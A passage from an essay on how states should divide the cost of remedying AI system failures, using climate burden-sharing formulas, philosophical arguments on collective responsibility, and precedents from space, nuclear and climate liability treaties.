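Brooks (2011), in *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities*, argues that Miller's procedure for identifying the responsible nation has an important flaw that earlier critics overlooked, and that a two-tier procedure would address it better.

A single round of weighing could go wrong. Suppose the builder state is bankrupt. It caused the failure, deserves the blame and made money from the system, so its links to the patients are easily the strongest. If we add up the links and assign the whole remedy to the state with the highest total, the patients will get nothing. The opposite mistake, which Brooks pointed out in 2002, is to let off the state at fault because a bystander is more capable.

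Two tiers can prevent both mistakes if each deals with a separate question. In the first, we could identify the states able to put the situation right and choose among them by their other links. In the second, we could decide who should ultimately bear the cost, and the builder's fault would count even if the builder had to pay over many years. This is only one way to fill the two tiers, but it would let a capable state help first and recover its costs later.

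The second tier still needs a rule for dividing the burden when there are claims against several states. Brooks also noted in 2002 that no international mechanism makes responsible states help or holds those at fault to account. A better procedure wouldn't create one.

### A formula from climate policy

Climate researchers have developed a formula for combining grounds. The Greenhouse Development Rights framework, whose developers include Paul Baer, Tom Athanasiou and Sivan Kartha, divides the cost of dealing with climate change among countries according to both their responsibility for emissions and their capacity to pay. The second edition of the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework* sets out the calculation.

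It begins with a development threshold of $7,500 per person per year, adjusted for local prices. A country's capacity is its people's total income above that line, so that nobody's spending on necessities counts. The calculation uses individual incomes because averages can mislead. In Fairland, a million people each earn $5,000. Unfairland has the same population and average income, but 99% of its people earn $1,000 and the rest earn $401,000. Fairland has no capacity, while Unfairland has about $3.9 billion.

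Responsibility is a country's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels since 1990, leaving out those that come from consumption below the threshold. The reasoning is that emissions from cooking a meal don't create a debt in the way that emissions from jet travel do. After converting both measures into shares of the world total, the researchers combine them in a responsibility and capacity indicator:

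RCI = *a* × *R* + *b* × *C*

Here *R* is the country's share of responsibility and *C* its share of capacity. The weights *a* and *b* add up to 1, and the researchers set each at 0.5. These were their projections for 2010:

| Share of the world total (%) | Responsibility | Capacity | RCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36.4 | 29.7 | 33.1 |
| European Union | 22.6 | 28.8 | 25.7 |
| China | 5.2 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
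| Brazil | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| South Africa | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| India | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The shares change as countries grow. The researchers expected China's share to reach 15.2% by 2030 and the American share to fall to 25.5%. A country's bill is its share multiplied by the total cost. If climate action cost 1% of world income in 2020, or about $944 billion, the United States would owe $275 billion and India $11 billion. The Climate Equity Reference Project, which grew out of this work, still recalculates such an index for each country and year.

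For AI, a state's contribution to the danger would replace its emissions, although the contribution is much harder to measure. We could also add a third term for benefit.

### What the weights change

If causation has a weight of 50%, capacity 30% and benefit 20%, A's share of the hospital bill is (0.5 × 60%) + (0.3 × 45%) + (0.2 × 50%) = 53.5%. The table compares this with A's share when capacity has the largest weight.

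| Share of the bill (%) | Weights of 50, 30 and 20 | Weights of 20, 60 and 20 | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53.5 | 49 | 45 to 60 |
| B | 26.5 | 25 | 20 to 30 |
| C | 9.5 | 8 | 5 to 15 |
| D | 10.5 | 18 | 0 to 25 |

The two sets of weights reflect very different views of justice, but A's share falls by only 4.5 points and B's by 1.5. A weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest inputs, so no choice of weights could bring A below 45% or above 60%. Each developer's inputs are similar because in this example the states that create the danger are also rich and profit from it.

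D is more sensitive. Its bill rises from $1.05 billion to $1.8 billion, and it would owe nothing if only causation counted.

The choice between adding and multiplying can matter even more to D. The framework's first edition, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Right to Development in a Climate Constrained World*, raised responsibility to the power of 0.4 and capacity to the power of 0.6, then multiplied the results. The researchers then switched to addition, which, according to the project's website, Greenhouse Development Rights (2009), gives more reasonable results for outlier countries and changes little for most others.

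D is such an outlier. If we leave benefit aside and use the first edition's weights, adding the grounds gives A 51%, B 27%, C 7% and D 15%. Multiplying them and rescaling to 100% gives A about 60%, B 32%, C 8% and D nothing, because D's contribution is zero. A state that multiplies the grounds therefore assumes that nobody owes anything without having contributed, which is a moral claim that Goodin and Caney would reject.

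### A poor developer

The weight given to each ground matters much more when a state ranks high on one ground and low on another. Suppose a fifth state, E, is poor but has a careless AI company whose open-weight model creates much of the danger. Foreign investors took most of the company's profits.

| Percent | Causation | Capacity | Benefit | Bill with weights of 50, 30 and 20 | Bill with weights of 20, 60 and 20 |
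|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 45 | 50 | 41 | 44 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 25 | 15 | 10.5 | 18 |
| E | 40 | 5 | 5 | 22.5 | 12 |

E owes $2.25 billion with the causation-heavy weights and $1.2 billion with the others. If its government raises only $5 billion a year in taxes, it owes 45% of a year's revenue in the first case and 24% in the second. D pays most of what E saves. The climate figures include real cases like this. South Africa's share would be 1.3% if only responsibility counted and 0.6% if only capacity did, while Brazil's would rise from 1.1% to 2.3%.

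A fixed order is harsher on E at first, since E owes $4 billion on grounds of causation. But if E can afford only $1 billion, the others divide the remaining $3 billion according to capacity, and D's share is about $0.8 billion. D therefore pays less than under either set of weights, while A pays more, about $4.9 billion.

E might also appeal to the distinction between necessities and luxuries. If its company built the model to read X-rays in villages without doctors, E could argue that the project belongs below the development threshold, like the fuel for a poor family's stove. This is a good reason not to hold E responsible for risks that it couldn't avoid. It doesn't excuse the company for skipping cheap tests, which would have delayed the villagers' X-ray readings by only a month.

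E's poverty reduces what it should pay, but E must still stop the next dangerous release. The other states need E's cooperation to prevent that release, so they have a practical reason to accept weights that favour E. The framework's developers defended it in the same way. They said its real justification was realism rather than morality, because rich countries couldn't stabilise the climate without poor ones, and poor ones wouldn't commit to anything that threatened their development.

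### Are the weights arbitrary?

Nobody has derived a weight of 50% for causation from a moral principle, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could. The framework's history supports the complaint. Between its two editions, the weight on capacity fell from 0.6 to 0.5 and the threshold from $9,000 to $7,500. The first edition admits to "elements of arbitrariness", but adds that any attempt to turn ethical principles into practical measures will have some. The second denies that its figures are arbitrary, while accepting that other weights are defensible.

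Doing without numbers doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to pay a particular amount. If Miller's panel charged D $1.5 billion, it would have given some weight to D's capacity, whether or not it stated that weight. A ranking gives causation all the weight until the contributors run out of money. A published formula at least lets D see which number led to its bill and dispute that number. The framework's website has a calculator that lets anyone change the weights and the threshold.

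States can also agree on limits without agreeing on exact weights. Suppose the five states agree only that each of the three grounds should get at least a fifth of the total weight. A's share must then be between 40% and 46%, and B's is exactly 20%. The states would still have a real dispute over D's share (8% to 18%) and E's (12% to 26%), but they would agree on how to divide most of the bill.

Miller's mountain example raises a harder problem, because how much each ground weighs seems to depend on the situation. Collins agrees that different grounds matter more in different contexts, and doubts we can often say that one is, for instance, exactly twice as important as another. States could partly answer this objection by using different weights for different costs. Capacity could count most in an emergency, when somebody has to pay within hours, and causation could count most in the final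 settlement.

Another danger is double counting. A's profits from AI make it richer, so the same money raises its share under both capacity and benefit. Counting only the gains from cutting safety as benefit would reduce the overlap, because most of A's wealth would then count only under capacity.

A formula seems fairest for prevention, when nobody yet knows whose system will fail and every state gains from protection. After a failure, D has a strong objection to paying 10% of the bill while A can afford all of it. The contributors should then pay first, and states with the capacity to pay should cover any shortfall.

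### The rules that suit the negotiators

Even if philosophers agreed on the weights, governments would probably choose their own. A does best if only capacity counts, and D does best if only causation counts. When E appears, A's share of causation falls to 35%, lower than its share of capacity or benefit, so its diplomats now have a reason to argue for "polluter pays".

Climate diplomacy offers some evidence that this happens. In 2004, Lange, Löschel and colleagues contacted 1,695 people involved in climate policy, and 230 took part in their survey. The researchers asked which fairness rules the major parties favoured and why, and compared the answers with estimates of what each rule would cost each party. The study appeared as *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations* (2007) and, in revised form, as *On the Self-Interested Use of Equity in International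 Climate Negotiations* (2010).

Four of the rules could divide the whole burden. One gave every person in the world an equal right to emit, and another cut every country's emissions by the same percentage. The other two charged countries in proportion to their emissions ("polluter pays") or their income. Fifty-three percent of respondents thought equal percentage cuts mattered most to the United States, whose emissions per person were high. The most common answer for the developing countries in the G77 and China was equal emissions per person (38%), and for the European Union it was "polluter pays" (55%).

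Most respondents believed that material self-interest played an important role in these choices by the United States (94%), Russia (89%), and the G77 and China (86%). They viewed the EU more favourably, with 88% thinking it was responding to the public's sense of fairness. The EU also had a reputation for supporting exemptions for poor countries against its own financial interest, but the researchers estimated that these exemptions would have cost it much less than they would have cost the United States or Russia.

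Respondents were also less likely to see self-interest as important to their own side's position. Among those from the EU, 52% thought it was important to the EU's position, compared with 71% of those from the G77 and China. For the position of the G77 and China, the figures were 97% of EU respondents and 75% of respondents from those countries. Lange and colleagues reported in 2009 that people were also more likely to see good motives in regions that supported the rule they personally preferred.

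The survey measured what people believed about governments, not what the governments were thinking, and fewer than one in seven of those contacted replied. Some answers also fit the theory poorly. Respondents saw the G77 and China as strong supporters of charging by income, even though Lange and colleagues expected this to be expensive for those countries as their economies grew. The researchers say they are far from proving their theory.

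A self-interested argument can still be a good one. E would benefit from exempting poor states, and perhaps poor states should be exempt. But negotiators should be suspicious of a weight that a government proposes only after calculating its own bill. If states chose the weights before collecting the figures, they would find it harder to pick the rule that suited them. This wouldn't work perfectly, since A already knows that it is rich and D that it builds nothing.

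### Which citizens should pay?

A must also decide whom to charge. Collins's rule that a state should divide the cost according to the grounds of its duty is easy to apply in the four-state example. With the causation-heavy weights, A owes $5.35 billion, of which $3 billion comes from causation, $1.35 billion from capacity and $1 billion from benefit. It could raise the $3 billion from the AI companies and others who contributed to the danger, the $1.35 billion from progressive taxes, and the $1 billion from the people who profited.

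This gives every taxpayer a reason that applies to them. Collins considers Americans who protested against the 2003 invasion of Iraq and then had to help pay for aid to Iraqis whose lives it had ruined. The protesters could rightly object if the state's duty came only from wrongdoing, but if it came from America's capacity to help, they should pay like anyone else with the same income. Similarly, a citizen of A who campaigned for strict AI tests would owe nothing towards the $3 billion but would still owe part of the $1.35 billion.

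Taxpayers should fund the capacity share, rather than the people who have the relevant skills. Collins discusses a British duty to treat climate refugees. That duty rests on Britain's ability to train and pay doctors, so taxpayers owe the money, not the doctors. For the same reason, the engineers who restart the hospital wards should receive their normal wages.

Everyone could also pay equally. The political philosopher Avia Pasternak defends equal shares for people who act together in solidarity, like strangers who push a car out of the mud and all deserve the same thanks. Collins replies that if they push too far and run over the owner's cat, the person whose job was to check the road should accept more than an equal share of the anger. Equal shares also weaken the incentive to be careful. If A's taxpayers always paid for AI companies' failures, the companies would have less reason to test.

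Sometimes no individual seems to be at fault, as in the Air New Zealand crash. Collins answers that people cause disorganisation by ignoring problems, believing implausible excuses or failing to challenge one another. These people can bear some of the cost even if they are hard to identify.

### When no living citizen fits the ground

A state can also outlive everyone who committed the wrong. Suppose an AI system that A's companies build today fails in 2110 while still running hospital equipment. A still owes its share, but everyone who built or approved the system is dead, so nobody is left to pay the $3 billion assigned on the ground of causation, which Collins calls a shortfall.

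Collins would fill the gap from the other grounds, where they are strong enough. In one example, Australia owes Aboriginal Australians $1 billion, with 50% of the duty based on wrongdoing, 30% on capacity and 20% on benefit. If no living Australian had done wrong, which Collins notes is false, capacity and benefit would keep their proportions and cover the whole sum, at 60% and 40%. In A's case, progressive taxes would cover about $1.7 billion of the missing $3 billion, and people who still profited from the old system would pay the other $1.3 billion.

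But the death of the wrongdoers can't make the living owe more than their own links to the victims justify. If Australia's capacity and benefit would justify only half a billion dollars, it should pay only that. Where the remaining grounds are too weak, Collins suggests that many states might share the cost.

It may seem unjust for victims to lose money because the culprits have died. Collins answers by first citing the philosopher Leif Wenar's observation that nobody demands reparations for the attack on Pearl Harbor or the British burning of the White House in 1814. Both were arguably unjust, but they haven't left Americans badly off today. Demands are strongest where people are still suffering or a relationship is still damaged, and in those cases capacity, benefit and ties are usually reasons to pay as well.

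The victims may still feel that they have received the wrong thing. They wanted A to pay for wronging them, but its citizens are paying because they are rich. Collins accepts that the original claim goes unmet, since meeting it would impose unfair costs on people who did nothing. But A could admit what it did and apologise, which would burden those people very little.

### Do outvoted citizens share the responsibility?

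Miller would ask more of citizens than Collins does. In one of Miller's examples, the employees who control a firm vote to keep a cheap process that pollutes a river. The minority who voted against it must help pay for the damage, because they receive the firm's benefits and had a fair chance to influence the decision. Miller extends this reasoning to nations, so A's citizens would share the cost of its reckless AI policy even if they had opposed it.

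In *A Critique of David Miller's Like Minded Group and Cooperative Practice Models*, Steinhoff (2014) rejects the argument entirely, holding that collective responsibility doesn't exist and that people are responsible only for what they do themselves. Steinhoff imagines a passenger who directs a taxi driver at every corner. Both benefit from the journey, both can influence it, and both know that driving endangers pedestrians. When something on the pavement distracts the driver and he hits a pedestrian, the passenger owes the victim nothing.

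The example damages Miller's argument less than it seems to, because the passenger chose the route but had no say in how closely the driver watched the road, whereas the firm's members voted on the pollution itself. Steinhoff's other example is stronger. Wong belongs to a club that goes to a bar on Sundays, where a member called Lee often starts fights. Wong votes to expel Lee but is always outvoted. Wong enjoys the club and has an equal vote, yet it seems clear that only Lee should pay for the injuries. A citizen who keeps voting for stricter AI laws and losing is in much the same position, except that a country is harder to leave than a club.

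Miller also argues that when a mob damages a neighbourhood and nobody can tell who did what, we should begin by holding every participant equally responsible. Steinhoff replies that our ignorance can't make people responsible. If one of two identical twins committed a murder and we can't find out which, it doesn't follow that both deserve punishment.

If Steinhoff is right, A can't charge its citizens simply for being citizens. Collins's proposal is mostly unaffected, because it charges people for their own contributions, gains and ability to help. His objection would mainly apply where A can't identify the people responsible and charges everyone instead. Steinhoff accepts that an authority can sometimes justifiably assign equal shares when it doesn't know who did what, but denies that this makes the people it charges responsible.

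*Justifying Liability for State Remedial Duties* (2022) reaches a compatible conclusion about international law. It examines nine possible reasons for making ordinary people bear the burden of remedying their state's wrongs, including benefit, authorisation and a duty to support valuable institutions. Several of these reasons often apply, but in practice the burden is likely to be fully justified only as the lesser evil.

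On that reasoning, A may tax citizens who opposed its AI policy if the patients would otherwise go without working wards. But A should first take what it can from the companies and officials at fault. If it later recovers more from them, it should use that money to repay the taxpayers.

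## How have treaties on other dangerous technologies divided the cost?

Governments have argued over who should pay when a satellite crashes, a reactor leaks, or bomb tests and emissions harm people in other countries. Most of the resulting agreements rely on grounds that Miller would recognise, but they also show that states have usually been willing to pay much less than those principles suggest.

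### A satellite falls on Canada

On 24 January 1978, the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 broke up over Canada and scattered radioactive debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Some fragments were radioactive enough to kill. Both countries had joined the United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971), which makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground, so Canada didn't have to show that Soviet engineers had been careless.

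This applies the contribution principle without requiring fault. The launching state must pay enough to restore the victims to the condition they would have been in without the damage. It is excused only to the extent that the victims' side caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence. When two satellites collide in space, however, a state pays only if it was at fault. A likely reason is that both states chose to take part in a dangerous activity, while a Canadian trapper under the debris, like the hospital patients, did not.

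Canada's search and clean-up lasted until October 1978 and cost almost C$14 million. Its statement of claim, which appears with the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), asked for C$6,041,174.70. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) explains that Canada left out what it would have spent on its personnel and equipment anyway. Canada still had to justify claiming for a clean-up, because the convention covers death, injury and damage to property. It argued that the debris had damaged property by making land unfit for use, and that Canada had a duty to limit the harm by acting quickly.

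In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half of the claim and a little over a fifth of the full cost. The agreement did not expressly admit liability. It also settled "all matters connected with" the crash, although Canada had earlier reserved the right to claim for damage discovered later. A country whose hospitals used a faulty AI system would be unwise to accept such a clause before it knew where else the system was running.

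The convention gave Canada little leverage. If negotiations fail for a year, either state can demand a three-member claims commission, but the commission's decision is only a recommendation unless both states have agreed to be bound by it. Still, the low payment doesn't prove that the convention failed, since governments settle claims for many reasons.

Canada first needed information about the reactor on board, and it asked the Soviet ambassador for details on the day of the crash. The ambassador offered to send specialists, and Canadian officials replied that they urgently needed answers. According to the claim, the Soviet government supplied some in March and more in May. To avoid a similar delay, an AI treaty could require the builder state to hand over technical records immediately, before anyone discusses payment.

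The United States offered help within minutes of the satellite's re-entry and spent about $3 million on the clean-up. It never made repayment a condition, and Canada left the American costs out of its claim. The convention requires capable states only to "examine the possibility" of helping when a crash causes large-scale danger and the affected country asks. The third country in the hospital example could meet that requirement without sending its engineers.

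The convention is more useful when several states share responsibility. A launching state is any state that launches the object, pays another state to launch it, or has its territory or facility used for the launch. The victim can claim the whole sum from any of them, and the state that pays can then recover money from the others. If two states' satellites collide and the wreckage lands on a third state, the first two divide the compensation according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish how far each was at fault.

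The satellite rule is probably the closest existing rule to one for an AI race. In the rivalry race, the Shapley value divided a bill of $12 billion into $7 billion for A and $5 billion for B. Under the satellite rule, each would pay $6 billion if nobody could establish their fault. This division is cruder, but the victims wouldn't have to wait for it, because they could collect the full $12 billion from whichever state could pay.

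### Pooling the cost of a reactor accident

A serious reactor accident could cost more than the state where it happened can afford. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (published 1998), states pool money for such cases. The treaty dates from 1997 and took effect in 2015.

The state where the reactor stands must first ensure that at least 300 million SDR is available. An SDR is a unit of account of the International Monetary Fund, worth slightly more than a pound. The plant's operator is liable whether or not it was at fault, and must have insurance or other financial security. If the claims exceed the national amount, the treaty's members contribute public money according to a formula:

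contribution = (300 × *M*) + (0.1 × *K* × *u* / *U*)

Here *M* is the thermal power of a member's reactors in megawatts, and *K* is the total that all members owe for their reactors. The member's UN rate of assessment, *u*, is the percentage of the UN's budget that it pays, and *U* is the sum of all members' rates. These rates depend mainly on national income, so the formula combines a measure of the danger each state creates with a measure of its ability to pay.

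The members in this example are invented, and the contributions are in millions of SDR.

| Member | Reactors (megawatts) | UN rate (%) | Owed for reactors | Owed for UN rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large nuclear state | 250,000 | 22 | 75 | 6.6 | 81.6 |
| Small nuclear state | 20,000 | 4 | 6 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| State without reactors | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| All others together | 130,000 | 10 | 39 | 3 | 42 |
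| Total | 400,000 | 40 | 120 | 12 | 132 |

The small nuclear state and the state without reactors have the same UN rate, but the nuclear state owes six times as much. About 91% of the fund's money is assessed on reactors and 9% on UN rates, whereas the climate formula weighted responsibility and capacity equally.

Reactor power is only a rough measure of danger, since an old and badly run plant counts as much as a safe one of the same size. It also partly measures benefit, because larger reactors usually produce more electricity to sell. A member pays even if it didn't contribute to the accident, because it creates the same kind of risk, much as everyone who creates a risk would pay into Handfield and Pisciotta's pool.

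A cap limits what the largest contributors pay. Unless the accident happened at one of its own plants, a member's share can't exceed its UN rate plus eight percentage points. The large nuclear state would pay at most 30% of the total, or 39.6 million SDR instead of 81.6 million, and under the formula no other member has to make up the missing 42 million. The IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC)*, a guide to the formula, explains that the cap is meant for the early years, when a few states would otherwise have to provide too much of the fund. The cap starts to rise once the members' reactors reach 625,000 megawatts.

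Half of the fund is reserved for damage outside the state where the accident happened, unless that state has itself made at least 600 million SDR available. Without this reserve, people near the plant might use up the money before foreigners received any. But the fund pays only for damage that members suffer, so a neighbouring country that hasn't joined gets nothing, even if the wind carries most of the radiation there.

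No state has had to pay yet, because there had been no calls on the fund when Britain was about to join, as its energy minister told Parliament (Shanks 2025, *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*). The fund would provide about £120 million per accident, of which Britain would owe about £6.6 million. That is about a thousandth of the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which the Japanese government has estimated at more than 20 trillion yen, or roughly £100 billion.

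In January 2026 the members agreed to stop charging states without reactors. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2026) gives the aim as "a more equitable allocation of financial burden". At first, only Benin and Montenegro would stop contributing, and the fund would lose about £4,000, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026).

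The amendment matters more for its principle than for the money involved. A very rich country without reactors could join and owe nothing, as state D would if only causation counted. Ability to pay would affect only how much the nuclear states owed. The members also wanted the change for a practical reason, because they want more countries to join and having to pay might put them off. The amendment will take effect only when all 12 members have ratified it.

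### Who helps the victims of nuclear tests?

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, gives different duties to three groups of states. Under Article 6, a member must care for people within its jurisdiction who are harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons, and take steps to clean up contaminated land. Under Article 7, members that are able to help must assist the affected members and the victims. Article 7 also makes any member that has used or tested nuclear weapons responsible for providing adequate assistance.

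Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested hundreds of bombs, therefore has the most immediate duty to Kazakh victims. They need doctors now, and their own government runs the hospitals, though the arrangement looks unfair if we consider only causation. The treaty leaves other states' existing legal duties intact, so Kazakhstan can treat patients without giving up any claim against Russia. This resembles the version of Brooks's two tiers in which a capable state acts first and the parties settle the final cost later.

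The treaty fails on the final cost. It had 75 members and 26 other signatories at the end of November 2026, according to nuclear-news' *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’* (2026), but no nuclear-armed state has joined. No member is known to have used or tested a nuclear weapon, so the duty based on causation currently binds no state. States with a duty based on capacity haven't set up a shared fund either. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that governments reviewing the treaty agreed to help communities harmed by testing but put off creating an international trust fund.

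If an AI treaty followed this model and the state that built the system did not join, the country with the hospitals would have to treat its own patients and hope that other members sent engineers. If they did, the country would still be better off than with no treaty, but the state that built the system would avoid paying by refusing to sign.

### Paying without admitting liability

Rich countries have been more willing to pay for climate damage when payment doesn't count as an admission of liability. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they also decided that its article on loss and damage provided no basis for liability or compensation. In 2022 they agreed to create a fund to help developing countries with such losses, including destroyed homes and land lost to the sea. The fund began work in 2023, again on the understanding that it did not involve liability.

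Contributions to the climate loss and damage fund are voluntary. Developed countries are expected to take the lead, but no formula sets their shares. The United Arab Emirates, which counts as a developing country in the climate talks, also pledged $100 million. The fund relies on capacity and goodwill, though many of its supporters would also appeal to causation. It can help a country after a storm without anyone having to establish whose emissions made the storm worse.

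By 2025 governments had pledged more than $700 million to the UN fund for climate loss and damage, which is very little compared with the damage. The United States left the fund's board in March 2025. That November the fund invited its first funding requests and set aside $250 million for a start-up phase lasting through 2026. A country that receives a grant can repair some of the damage, but it has no right to a particular sum, and donors can stop giving.

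The Cosmos settlement also avoided an admission of liability, so states can use this method after a single accident as well as for a global problem. For AI, a voluntary fund could pay for engineers and backup equipment while investigators looked for the cause. It would be a poor substitute for what the builder state owed. Patients, like the victims Collins describes, may want the builder to admit what it did, and a disclaimer makes it easier for the builder to refuse.

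### The duty to prevent harm abroad

Countries can still bring legal claims outside the fund. In a July 2025 advisory opinion on states' climate obligations, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that the general law on harm to other states still applies alongside the climate treaties. It rejected the argument of several large emitters that the treaties had replaced that law. The opinion isn't binding, but it carries considerable authority.

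Under that law, a state must take appropriate care to prevent activities under its control from doing significant harm to the environment. The court held that climate change calls for a strict standard of care, but that the measures a state must take depend partly on its capabilities. A rich country with advanced technology must do more than a poor one. A state can also break this duty by failing to regulate private companies' greenhouse gas emissions.

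The duty is much older than climate law. Schwartz and Berlin describe the Trail Smelter case, in which fumes from a smelter in British Columbia damaged crops in Washington State. A tribunal held that no state may let fumes from its territory cause serious injury in another state, if the evidence is clear and convincing. It found Canada liable, ordered it to pay compensation, and set rules for running the smelter to prevent further damage.

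It based its reasoning largely on disputes between American states. In one, Georgia wanted to stop a copper company in Tennessee from polluting its air, and the US Supreme Court held that Georgia could insist on this even if stopping the pollution did Georgia's own citizens more harm than good. Schwartz and Berlin take the case to show that a defence of reasonableness carries less weight between states than within one. A single country can decide that some people should bear a harm for the public good, but two countries may not agree on what the public good is. Similarly, a builder state can't simply decide for the patients that its AI system's benefits are worth the danger to them.

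But a state doesn't have to remove every danger. Schwartz and Berlin mention a dispute between two Swiss cantons over a shooting range in Aargau, from which stray bullets endangered people in Solothurn. The Swiss Federal Court stopped the shooting, but allowed it again once Aargau had taken precautions. It thought Solothurn was asking too much by demanding no danger at all.

A builder state that ordered thorough tests might likewise fulfil its duty of prevention, even if the tests missed the fault that shut down the wards. It would then owe the patients nothing under that duty, but a rule like the one for satellites would make it pay. In its Cosmos claim, Canada argued that absolute liability had become a general principle for all high-risk activities. If so, the builder might have to pay even without a new treaty. No tribunal ruled on the argument, and the court's emphasis on care in 2025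 gives it little support.

A careless state doesn't automatically owe compensation, because the court required a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the state's breach and the damage. A country seeking compensation for a flood would have to show that climate change contributed to it, and then how far a particular state was responsible for the damage. The court accepted that this is harder than tracing local pollution, but did not accept that it is impossible.

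Scientists understand how emissions warm the planet, but the gases from thousands of sources mix in the air, which makes it hard to trace damage to one source. With AI, the difficulty may be explaining how the harm happened. The hospitals may know exactly which company supplied their system and still be unable to explain why it failed. If a court decided that the breach had caused damage but couldn't establish the exact amount, it could sometimes estimate an overall sum, as the International Court of Justice did in 2022 when it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for damage during a war. That method wouldn't help the patients if they couldn't first prove the causal link, so they might still need Barry's lower standard of proof.

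### Does the law already require states to regulate AI?

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* focuses on what states must do before a disaster, which avoids the need to prove who caused it. It combines the right to life with the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when harm could be serious and irreversible. The paper argues that this principle is part of general international law. If so, states must already regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though experts disagree about its size.

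The argument suits extinction, which compensation can't remedy. It would also add to existing rules. The paper notes that the European Union's AI Act requires some systems to have a safe shutdown mechanism but doesn't directly address extinction. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which the paper describes as the first binding international treaty on AI risks, doesn't directly address it either.

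The argument is weakest in its reliance on the precautionary principle, whose exact legal meaning is still disputed, as the paper acknowledges. A government could also accept the principle and claim that very light rules were precaution enough. And a duty that binds every state doesn't give any particular state special responsibility. A country without an AI industry would have the same duty to protect life as one with several frontier developers, but regulating developers would do little in the first country.

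The climate opinion suggests a way to fill this gap. If the care a state must take depends on its capabilities, the states that control frontier developers must do most to regulate them. This extends the court's reasoning, which concerned the environment, but it fits the philosophical arguments well because causation and capacity both point to those states.

### What would carry over to AI?

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* says that an effective compensation system for AI would probably combine liability without fault, pooled funds, and rules for directing claims to a particular party. It doesn't propose a specific institution, on the grounds that the political obstacles are too great.

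COVID-19 vaccine injury schemes show why liability without fault is attractive. An international programme compensated people with serious injuries without requiring proof of negligence, which also helped people in countries with weak courts. But vaccines protected the public, while private companies build most AI for profit. *Unbounded Harms* warns that if governments paid for injuries from AI, taxpayers would bear the losses and the companies would keep the gains. Charging the companies first, and using public money only when they can't pay, would answer much of this objection.

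Directing claims to one party saves victims from suing everyone in a long supply chain. In nuclear law that party is the plant's operator, and the companies that supplied the reactor are protected from claims. *Unbounded Harms* reports that Germany and Austria contested this arrangement while states were drafting an earlier nuclear treaty, because it could let negligent parties escape liability. Copying it directly would be worse for AI, because when a hospital runs an AI system, the hospital may be the closest equivalent of the plant's operator. It would then be liable for its own patients' injuries, and the developer would owe nothing.

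An AI treaty should therefore direct most claims to the developer, which knows more about the system and usually has more money. The hospital could still be liable if it ignored a warning or switched off a safeguard. A developer may be a small company that can't pay, so its home state would need to guarantee a minimum amount, as states with reactors do.

Harm is easier to trace to satellites and reactors than to some AI systems. One of the Cosmos fragments had Cyrillic letters, and the Soviet Union admitted that the debris was from its satellite. Reactors stay in one place, and members of the nuclear convention must give three months' notice before bringing nuclear material to a new reactor. States could similarly register frontier AI systems before release and require developers to keep records of how the systems behave. This would help after an accident in a system that the developer runs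 itself, but less if criminals altered an open-weight model and used it from an unidentified country.

| Danger | Can victims identify the source? | Could money cover the loss? | Most useful model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident in a system the developer runs | Usually, if the developer keeps records | Often | The satellite rule, with a shared fund for larger losses |
| Misuse of an open-weight model | Often the model, but not always the attacker | Sometimes | A shared fund, so that victims needn't find the attacker |
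| Loss of control | Perhaps, but too late to prevent the harm | Perhaps not at all | The duty of prevention |

The Space Liability Convention gives a country one year to claim after it learns, or should have learned, of the damage and which state is liable. One of the European nuclear treaties now allows 30 years for personal injuries, because radiation can cause cancer long after exposure. A fault in an AI system could also stay hidden for years, so the time limit for AI claims should start when victims can reasonably discover the fault.

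Suppose an AI fund of $10 billion used the nuclear formula, with computing power in place of reactors. The United States has about 75% of the computing power and China about 15%, according to Epoch AI's figures for AI supercomputers. Their UN assessment rates are 22% and about 20%. If every UN member joined, the United States would owe about $7 billion, China $1.5 billion and all other members together $1.4 billion.

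If the failure came from another country, the cap would limit the United States' payment to 30%, or $3 billion, and the fund would shrink to about $6 billion. In the nuclear case, new members with reactors can reduce the largest state's share, but the AI example already assumes that every state has joined. An AI treaty would need a higher cap or a rule requiring other members to cover the shortfall.

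The United States might not join without a low cap. *Unbounded Harms* predicts that competition between the United States and China will make any liability agreement hard to reach, since each may prefer an advantage over its rival to a shared fund. The United States, Japan and India joined the nuclear convention, but it requires only modest sums from its members. The treaty on nuclear weapons requires much more of the nuclear powers, and none of them has joined.

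The Space Liability Convention is more encouraging. Both superpowers joined it during the Cold War, although it sets no upper limit on what a launching state might owe. Each had reason to fear damage from the other's falling satellites as well as claims over its own. The United States and China are in a similar position with AI, because a failure in either country's systems could shut down hospitals in the other. But a launching state could expect to pay for a few accidents at most, while a state with a large AI industry might face claims from all over the world. The United States and China might find it easier to start with liability for serious accidents in systems that their own developers run, and add a shared fund later.

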